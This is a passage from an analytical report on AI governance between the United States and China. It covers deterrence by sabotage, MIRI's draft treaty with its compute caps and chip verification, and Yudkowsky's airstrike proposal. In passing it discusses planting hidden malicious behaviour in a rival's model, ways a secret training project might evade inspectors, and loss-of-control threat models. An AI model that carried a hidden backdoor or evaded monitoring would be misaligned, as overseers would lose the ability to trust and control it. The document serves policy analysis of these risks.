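The success rate that sabotage needs also falls if winning is worth less. Suppose a state that wins the race has a 30% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, an outcome it values at −200. A prize of 100 is then worth only 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. With L at 50 and a restrained rival, sabotage has to succeed only 17% of the time. If the risk of losing control were 40%, the prize would be worth −20, and the state would prefer mutual restraint even without a threat. It might still race if it thought its rival was racing, because coming second could be even worse.

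Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* weighs the advantage of moving first against the shared risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of the basic games, but that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is mostly about how large the shared risks are and whether governments take them seriously enough to change their behaviour.

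### Could China do enough damage?

David Abecassis of MIRI, whose three conditions for a red line are described above, sets four more for the threat itself. The builder must believe that the threatening state can carry out the threat, and that it is willing to. The threatened harm must outweigh what the builder stands to gain. The builder's leaders must also respond to incentives, though they need not be perfectly rational.

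He doubts that China or the United States could do enough damage to meet the condition about ability. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the end and could then restore a copy saved before the attack. Malicious code that destroys hardware would have to reach many chips of different designs, run by different organisations, before anyone turned off the power. Missiles would also have difficulty reaching enough chips. In the delay model, most of these attacks set the developer back somewhat but leave d well below t.

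Abecassis has also watched people act out the confrontation in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, where they play governments and other actors during a race to advanced AI. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides still made progress, but more slowly, and the situation was fairly stable. Abecassis has not yet encountered a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

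He calls this a limited sample, and it is weak evidence about how much damage real attacks would do. The person running a game decides how long a datacentre stays out of action, and that ruling could determine the result. The exercises are probably more informative about what people choose to do. The players kept going after their rivals had sabotaged them, and they treated sabotage as a setback to expect in the race.

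In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that attacks would have a lasting effect. A developer can rebuild a destroyed datacentre or move its training to another one. It may also learn to spread training across many sites, or put its chips underground. Each of these measures would make sabotage less effective, and some would make the project harder to find.

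Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening is difficult. The datacentres behind frontier AI hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and they are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Blocking them would do far more damage than ruining a training run, since a developer cannot rebuild without chips. But it would also be extremely dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues note, much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already lead to war between the United States and China.

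Hardening also takes time and money away from research. Suppose the American developer in the delay model spends an extra six months protecting its project, and this reduces the time lost to each attack from two months to one. The project now needs 30 months of work and loses one month in every six, so it takes 36 months, the same as with attacks and no hardening. If China never attacks, the project still takes 30 months instead of 24, so the threat alone delays it by six months. The developer would do better if hardening took less time or if it could reuse the protection for its next project.

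Rendall and colleagues observe that AI might improve cybersecurity but is also a powerful tool for defeating it. If AI let a state carry out expert intrusions with few resources, the state could attack much more often, which would reduce t in the delay model.

After breaking into a company, an attacker still has to do damage that takes months to repair. The country that leads in AI will usually have the best tools for finding weaknesses in its own datacentres. That is a problem for a theory that requires the country that is behind to be able to stop the leader.

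China may have other ways to reduce the American advantage. Delaney suggests that it could hide malicious behaviour in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. American generals might then hesitate to use the model for anything important, even if it worked perfectly. China could also steal a finished model. One of the proposal's authors replied beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would not stop frontier development, because both countries could then use the most advanced model to build the next.

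### Would China carry out the threat?

Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from hacking and hired saboteurs to the assassination of leading researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the more severe ones. This weakens deterrence, because the attacks that might set American AI back by years are mostly the ones China would be most afraid to carry out. A few high-altitude nuclear explosions could wreck electronics across the continental United States, but they might well start a nuclear war.

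Even hacking carries some of this risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States might therefore deter China from carrying out its threat, and if the American government expected this, it would have less reason to heed the threat. China's leaders might even prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

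Wildeford and Delaney think this is one of the ways the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A government can tell when a rival has launched nuclear missiles, knows who launched them, and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive to destroy the attacker. Everyone understands this in advance. A state watching a rival's AI project may be unsure what it is looking at, whether the project is dangerous yet, and whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their proposal relies on disabling a dangerous project before it succeeds, so retaliation does not need to be certain. That removes the need for weapons that survive a first strike. But a state that acts early, unlike one retaliating against a nuclear attack, still has to be willing to start the conflict.

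Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself explosively. A government might therefore become willing to attack only when it had little time left to do anything useful.

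War is more likely if leaders become convinced earlier that AI will be powerful. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would lead a state to attack now rather than face a stronger rival later. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) summarizes its answer as that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He says this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials who do not understand what advanced AI could do will prepare badly for it, but those who do may be more tempted to attack. Deterrence by sabotage has the same difficulty, because China's threat is credible only if its leaders are frightened enough to act.

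Delaney observes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. China might then hit datacentres, as it would ports or power stations, because they helped the enemy to fight. Such an attack would show that datacentres are vulnerable, but it would give little evidence of whether China would start a war to stop an AI project.

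The last of Abecassis's conditions, that the builder responds to costs and benefits, is uncertain too. A cautious American government might abandon a project that had a high chance of failing and starting a conflict, even if the potential benefit was enormous. But private companies do most of the work, and Abecassis suggests that a government might let them continue for fear that interfering would lose the country's lead. Uncertainty about superintelligence could make leaders more careful, or make them assume the worst about their rival and take greater risks.

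### Acting on a false alarm

The United States nearly acted on a false report about China in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that, during the war with Iran, a report had circulated across the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, but officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

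The incident shows that a military can begin preparing to use force against another nuclear power before it has properly checked the evidence. The claim in this case was about the cargo of one ship, and a report that an American company had fully automated its research would be much harder to check. But the incident had nothing to do with sabotaging AI, and nobody knows how China would have reacted if the operation had gone ahead.

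The people who found the mistake also had time to stop the operation. China might have less time if it believed superintelligence was a few weeks away. Rendall and colleagues add that states cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because the United States could enter a crisis without knowing that China had already compromised its systems, and both governments could expect to win.

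A false alarm would also make later threats less effective. If China sabotaged a project that Americans knew to be harmless, they would conclude that restraint did not protect them. In the model of the builder's choice, holding back would now carry some risk of sabotage too, so the United States would have less reason to hold back.

### What a delay is worth

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats and limited attacks would slow a determined rival and signal the other state's resolve, even if the rival did not stop. This is a reasonable reply to critics who treat anything short of a full stop as a failure. In the delay model, the original attacks give everyone an extra year, which could be very valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

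Whether the extra year is worth the danger depends on what would otherwise happen. Delaney compares a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks the race would almost certainly end in disaster might accept a substantial risk of war to prevent it, but someone who expects the United States to keep control of its AI, or who strongly dislikes the idea of sharing power with China, might not.

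These judgements lead to contradictory advice about datacentres. Delaney suggests that people who favour the threat of sabotage should want datacentres to be in remote places, as the original proposal recommends, and to have less than the strongest possible cybersecurity. People who would rather the United States raced should want it to harden its datacentres, spread out its training and promise severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to support research on verification, which would at least give governments the option of an agreement.

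An agreement is also the most plausible way for this confrontation to produce more than a delay. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. That would remove the main American reason to keep going, the fear that China will reach superintelligence first. But each country would want to check that the other was complying.

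## A draft treaty to stop development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a treaty the two countries might sign in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles would stop frontier development worldwide until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades. They call their numbers guesses and accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. David Abecassis is also the critic who doubted that a red line at automated research could work.

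### What the treaty would forbid

The central rule limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The draft bans runs of more than 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

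The ban starts below the frontier. R1, the DeepSeek model that surprised Washington in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep running these models but could not train them further in runs of more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring capabilities after training is also getting harder, at least for those that matter most to AI research.

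Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small private cluster is too slow for a forbidden training run. But it could reach the limit on further training of an existing model in 73 days, and some existing models are free to download. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that if a little extra training could produce a dangerous ability, other states would have very little warning.

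The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could make up for missing chips. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work could continue under supervision and which would be banned. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

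Deterrence by sabotage would permit much of this, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to attack only projects that threaten to give one state dominance.

| Activity | Deterrence by sabotage | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Running today's models for customers | Permits | Permits, on monitored chips |
| Training a larger general model, with people leading the research | Permits, unless rivals see a bid for dominance | Forbids above 10^24 operations |
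| Publishing a much more efficient training method | Permits | Restricts or forbids |
| Designing a faster AI chip | Permits | Restricts or forbids |
| Keeping 100 AI chips at an undeclared site | Permits | Forbids |
| Fully automated AI research | Threatens sabotage | Forbids |

The treaty would therefore stop ordinary frontier development years before anyone could call it a bid for dominance. Some improvement could continue, because the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting, which does not change the model itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Developers who could no longer train larger models would have good reason to work on prompting instead.

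### Joining, leaving and the two vetoes

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The body's head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

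The Council could act only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block its decisions. A challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, would need the Council's approval, so either country could block one on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learned. But the formal procedures would be much stronger against other members than against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

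The treaty would need other countries to join because a halt by the leaders alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. To attract other countries, the draft would let only members own large clusters of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members.

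A member could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This requirement would make leaving unattractive, but a government that left to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

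A government that threw the inspectors out could also move quickly. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. That is more than Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Superintelligence might need far more, but the country would be back at the frontier within weeks. Scher and colleagues say destroying the chips and the factories could make a breakout take a decade or more. They chose to preserve both so that people could keep using the AI they already have. As a possible safeguard, they suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's datacentres that would permanently disable the chips.

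### Finding the chips

Verification would begin with a search for existing chips. Owners would have to report them, and governments would compare the reports with the sales records of manufacturers and distributors. Satellites can spot large datacentres by their size, their heat and the power lines that feed them. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling. Inspectors would also visit sites such as aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use could hide a datacentre.

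All of these methods exist, but they work much better on large clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their timetable covers clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest. The two-year allowance is hard to reconcile with an article of the treaty that gives countries 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the limit.

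A hidden cluster of 100 chips would need about four months to reach 10^24 operations, and the result would still be weaker than models that anyone can already download. A secret project would need about 10,000 chips to reach 10^26 in the same time. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, 10 to 100 times that number. Those chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and gathering them in one place would create heat and power use that satellites can detect. Still, sales records alone could not convince American officials that China had declared all its chips.

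### Monitoring declared sites

Once inspectors had located the chips, they would have to make sure none went missing. Each country would give the technical body a list of its chips, with serial numbers where possible, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, since someone might otherwise repair it in secret.

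Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the datacentre, which is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan's disputed status would make it awkward for Taiwan to sign the treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the treaty that requires them.

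Nuclear inspections already use cameras, seals and resident inspectors, so this stage needs little new technology. But it would require a great deal of access, and some of the chips would belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes agreement easier but creates an obvious place to cheat.

### Checking what the chips are doing

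Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses of the same chips. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the jobs an operator had declared and check whether the results matched. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

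Chips with built-in, tamper-resistant monitoring could report what they were doing without revealing secrets, so inspectors would not have to live at the datacentre, but this technology is still at the research stage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, they want inspectors on site and any chips that inspectors cannot verify switched off.

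AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes a similar view of the technology and proposes relying on people instead. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies in both countries, where they could read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already log this information. Inspectors could also question staff and use AI systems to search the records for violations. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the sabotage proposal, suggested the idea. It is designed for a slowdown, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each experiment. Their job would be easier under a treaty that banned all large training runs.

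Companies would worry that inspections would expose their secrets. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, and it would presumably be even more reluctant to show the evidence to Chinese officials. AI Frontiers replies that rival states can already steal most of these secrets, so inspections would do the companies little harm. But the companies would have to stop trying to keep the Chinese government out.

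Scher and colleagues designed their draft to control training, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if a model could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used it. By August 2026 Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to solve the harder problem of checking whether thousands of permitted copies of a model were answering customers or designing a better model. Companies watch for some kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how comprehensive that monitoring is, and they think such checks might eventually become impossible.

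### Detecting secret research

A few people could do banned research with no datacentre to photograph. Under the draft, officials would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work comes close to the limits. Whistle-blowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

The top of the field is small enough to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Many more people could contribute, since the main AI conferences draw about 70,000. Inspectors would also get some indirect evidence of restricted research from the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits, because a run that used a new and unusually efficient method would probably have drawn on such research.

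A large secret programme would probably leak, since it would need many researchers and chips. A small group developing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might not, and the draft offers no dependable way to find such a group. This is the weakest part of the verification plan, and the limit on training depends on it.

### How a fixed cap wears out

If algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on operations allows more capable models every year. Suppose that a given amount of training becomes g times as effective each year. After t years, a run of C operations achieves what would have taken

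C × g^t

operations at the start. Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for g, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. In December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues put it at about 6. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the method, which places models on a common scale of capability and uses data on their training compute to separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better software.

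The difference between a g of 3 and a g of 6 is large because the gains compound each year. After three years, a fixed cap would permit what initially took 27 times as much compute if g is 3, and 216 times as much if g is 6.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Even some Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he says public estimates have usually been too high. The draft's cap is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that amount. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, it would take about two years and seven months before developers could match today's 10^26 run while staying under the cap. At threefold a year, it would take a little over four years.

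The technical body could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but after three years at the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 5 × 10^21 operations, below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in less than four days. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Either country could also veto each reduction.

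This is why the treaty has to restrict research as well as chips. For the cap to weaken by no more than a factor of ten over 20 years, algorithms could improve by only about 12% a year, compared with roughly 500% now.

The equation Tadepalli uses for the speed of software progress gives a rough idea of what this would take. If the treaty cut the compute available for AI research by 99% and changed nothing else, progress would fall to about 13% of its current speed, and algorithms would still improve by about 25% a year. If it also cut research labour by 90%, they would improve by about 7% a year, which is slow enough. Nobody has tested the equation under such extreme conditions, but it suggests the halt could last for decades only if most research stopped. AI systems that can do research make this harder, because they could replace much of the missing labour.

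The cap might lose its effect more slowly than these figures imply. Davidson observes that many improvements help mainly in very large training runs, which the treaty would ban. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so better algorithms would be hard to find without chips to test them on. But progress sometimes comes in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at a rate of threefold a year. Another discovery like that could weaken the cap before anyone had time to respond.

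### Would states agree?

Without the threat of force, a government could sign a treaty, wait for its rival to stop, and then carry on in secret or leave. The draft allows members to use force against violators as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues consider this essential to making it work. But they also think governments that understood the danger would want to stop anyway.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, shows how this could be true with an example. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly. Suppose also that it values a world it leads at 100 and extinction at zero. If its rival is holding back, racing is worth 50 on average, while holding back is worth 90% of the value the country puts on a world that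 neither side leads. It should therefore hold back if it values that world at more than about 56. But if its rival is racing, it will probably want to race too.

A country in this position would comply without fear of punishment as long as it was confident that its rival was complying, and verification could provide that confidence. The same reasoning fails for a government that thinks the risk of extinction is small. If it puts the risk at 5%, racing against a restrained rival is worth 95, and a shared world would have to be almost as good as one it led for restraint to be the better choice. Carlsmith accepts that such a government might race whatever anyone else did, and might not even want a treaty.

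So consent depends mainly on what governments believe, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China already requires developers to register and test their models, and that this has not dramatically slowed innovation. This shows that China can regulate its AI companies, but not that it would stop them. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to use a meeting in September to gain time for research on controlling AI. AI Frontiers expects that China would have a strong incentive to accept mutual inspections if the United States slowed down first, because mass unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism would hurt both countries. Neither argument shows that a government is close to accepting a halt that could last for decades.

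The United States would also give up more than China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American lead as one drawback of their plan. An American president would have to believe that the lead was worth less than it appeared, and convince the companies that have spent enormous sums to obtain it.

### The halt and the threat of sabotage compared

In May 2025, six months before the draft treaty, two of its authors, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The paper compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates each for four dangers. In the one Barnett and Scher prefer, states first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop development, and later use it. In the others, the American government races to build superintelligence itself, or leaves private companies mostly alone, or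 states restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They think the main advantages of threatening sabotage are that it slows AI development and requires little cooperation. But they point out that it is hard to detect and disable a project in time, and that some of the danger remains even when sabotage works. If the United States and China somehow stopped fearing each other's dominance, the two countries might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

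These ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, two researchers who favour a halt. The most doubtful is the low risk of war, which seems right if every country accepts the halt. It is less plausible if some countries resist, since the later treaty would let members attack those countries' datacentres. It may be fairest to compare a widely accepted halt with a standoff that nobody has agreed to, and in that case Barnett and Scher are probably right that the halt is safer.

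Carlsmith also doubts that a regime based on sabotage would stay stable if countries protected their projects against it, but he considers it a serious advantage that such a regime could arise without negotiation.

### What restraint buys and what it costs

Carlsmith thinks the main benefit of restraint is time to learn how to make the next generation of AI safe. A single company can gain a little of this time by using up its lead over competitors. To gain more, it needs its competitors, and eventually other countries, to slow down too.

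Even if the halt works perfectly, people would die during the delay whom safe superintelligence might have saved by curing diseases or preventing other disasters. Carlsmith puts the ordinary death rate at about 0.75% of the world's population a year, and the risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI that ends civilisation's prospects at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

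The same figures make a very long halt harder to justify. Over 30 years, about 20% of today's population would die at the ordinary rate. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. But at that level of risk, a 30-year halt could remove at most ten percentage points, so the people now alive would lose more than they gained. The answer changes if future generations count as well. Thirty years of waiting adds about three percentage points of other catastrophic risk, so the halt would be worthwhile if it removed more than three of the ten points. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight. Scher and colleagues also think the danger from AI is far greater than 10%, which would justify a longer wait whether or not future generations count.

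A real halt would have other drawbacks. Carlsmith worries most that controlling AI everywhere would concentrate power over it in a very small group, which under the draft treaty would initially be American and Chinese. Democracies might give up an advantage over authoritarian states. Progress could also build up unused and then reach an unprepared society all at once when the restrictions ended.

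How the halt would end therefore matters, but the draft is vague about it. Scher and colleagues suggest that AI safety researchers should first have a record of solving problems over several years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest that governments should have strong controls on misuse, and that any further development should take place in a single project under global monitoring. The two countries on the Council would have to agree to raise the limits, so either could keep the halt in force even if the other was ready to end it. The country that was ready could then wait or give its 12 months' notice.

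Carlsmith would rather lift restrictions in stages, letting developers move to the next level of capability once they meet the safety standards for it. He warns against demanding something close to proof of safety, because the other risks continue while everyone waits. He also wants researchers to use the time to study advanced AI systems, and to have AI do much of the safety work. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on AI for this, since the first systems capable of doing the work might be unsafe. If they are right, the halt may have to last until people solve the problem largely without AI, while the cap on training becomes a little less effective every year.

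## Agreements backed by the threat of attack

A treaty to stop frontier development needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed one in TIME in March 2023, two years before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed deterrence by sabotage. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He expects that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people, under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die.

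He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the compute in any training run, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

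Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional ones, and that he supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He would accept the risk that the other country retaliates with nuclear weapons. He also wants the allies to announce the threat well in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that a large training run could kill everyone, and Russia starts building a datacentre for one. If Russia expects the allies to back down and they do not, they could end up in a war that nobody intended. Even if the allies' fear of AI were mistaken, Russia would need to know what they would do.

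This threat and deterrence by sabotage both depend on detecting a forbidden project in time and on an attack that actually stops it. Yudkowsky's version makes both easier. A cluster of chips fills a large building that gives off heat, so it is easier to detect than the automated research done inside. The damage from an attack would also last longer. A developer that loses a datacentre today can buy more chips, but under the moratorium nobody could legally sell it any. It would have to smuggle chips or learn to make them, which could take years.

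The attackers would also have to give up the work they were attacking, whereas under deterrence by sabotage a state can carry on with whatever AI research its rivals tolerate. Yudkowsky says China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Applying the ban to the attackers makes the threat fairer, but the threatened country still has not agreed to it, and the allies' own intelligence agencies would decide whether that country had built a forbidden cluster. Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening outsiders would be extraordinary. He answers that a moratorium needing every country's signature would be impossible, though he does not expect governments to adopt his version either.

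### Moving the red line back to chips

In his paper for MIRI, Abecassis starts from Yudkowsky's proposal and reaches a fairly similar position. He wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether, with a red line at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in datacentres. The table compares these red lines with the one Hendrycks and colleagues suggested.

| Red line | What a rival must observe | What has to stop | Recovery after an attack |
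|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Activity inside a laboratory | Research without people | Weeks or months, if the chips survive |
| Concentrations of chips | Large buildings, power use and heat | Large training runs and many AI services | Months, or years if chips are hard to buy |
| Production of advanced chips | A few factories and their suppliers | Growth in the supply of AI hardware | Years |

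The earlier lines also leave more time to respond. A state that sees a rival building a datacentre can protest, impose sanctions and try limited sabotage before the building opens, but if it discovers only later that the rival has automated its research, it may have to choose quickly between attacking and doing nothing.

A government cannot tell from satellites whether chips are training new models or serving customers, so without inspectors on site it would have to threaten every large datacentre or risk missing the dangerous one. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring allows people to keep using AI chips safely. Inspections would therefore preserve benefits that would be lost under a threat alone.

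An early line is also harder to back with a believable threat, because the violations that are easiest to see are the least frightening. A government might risk war to stop AI research that was visibly running out of control, but it would be much less likely to bomb a factory that also makes chips for phones, years before anyone could use its products to build superintelligence.

Many large datacentres also already exist. A size limit below their present size would require companies to dismantle them, which is harder to achieve by threats than preventing new construction, while a limit above it would let today's frontier development continue. The limit would also have to keep falling as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, about 11,000 chips could do two years from now what takes 100,000 today. Without a treaty, each reduction in the limit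 would be a new threat.

This could amount to a halt in practice for a while, if the United States and China both set the limit below the size needed for frontier training, enforced it and obeyed it themselves. But threatening others does not oblige a state to obey the same limit. If only one country had the means to attack, it could stop its rival and carry on alone. Research on algorithms could also continue, since it needs no new factory, and would gradually make the limit less effective. The two countries would not have agreed on when to lift the restrictions, so these would last until one side stopped making the threat or the other decided that it could survive an attack.

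### What the draft treaty lets its members attack

MIRI's draft treaty would add an agreement to such a standoff while keeping the threat of attack. Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat in the treaty because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can limit abuse, though they say governments could leave it unstated, as similar agreements often do.

Under Article XII, a member may act when it has "credible evidence" that anyone is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

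The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so the member would not have to prove what the builder intended. This avoids much of the trouble with a red line at automated research, where states could argue indefinitely about whether a laboratory had crossed it. But a company could expose its country to attack by exceeding a numerical limit with a model nowhere near superintelligence. The requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate is supposed to prevent such an attack.

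The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ended. Other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression or retaliate for it.

In practice, the attacker would decide whether a violation had occurred, and the Executive Council would review the decision afterwards. But if the United States bombed a Chinese datacentre, the Council could not condemn the attack without American agreement. A separate dispute procedure is meant to give states a reason to wait. An accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough, but they accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what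 it considers necessary for its own security.

Members would have consented to these rules when they joined the treaty. They would also deny large clusters of AI chips to countries that had never consented, and might attack those countries for trying to acquire some. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A country that left the treaty would lose the right to own large clusters and remain a possible target.

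The enforcement clauses would probably work best against smaller countries. A government with one secret datacentre would face an alliance that was led by both superpowers and controlled the supply of chips. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other would have to weigh a strike against the danger of war, much as it would under deterrence by sabotage. The country considering a strike would have clearer evidence, and a better claim to international support because the violator had broken a promise. Those advantages could make its threat more believable, but attacking a nuclear power would be just as dangerous.

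### Switches instead of missiles

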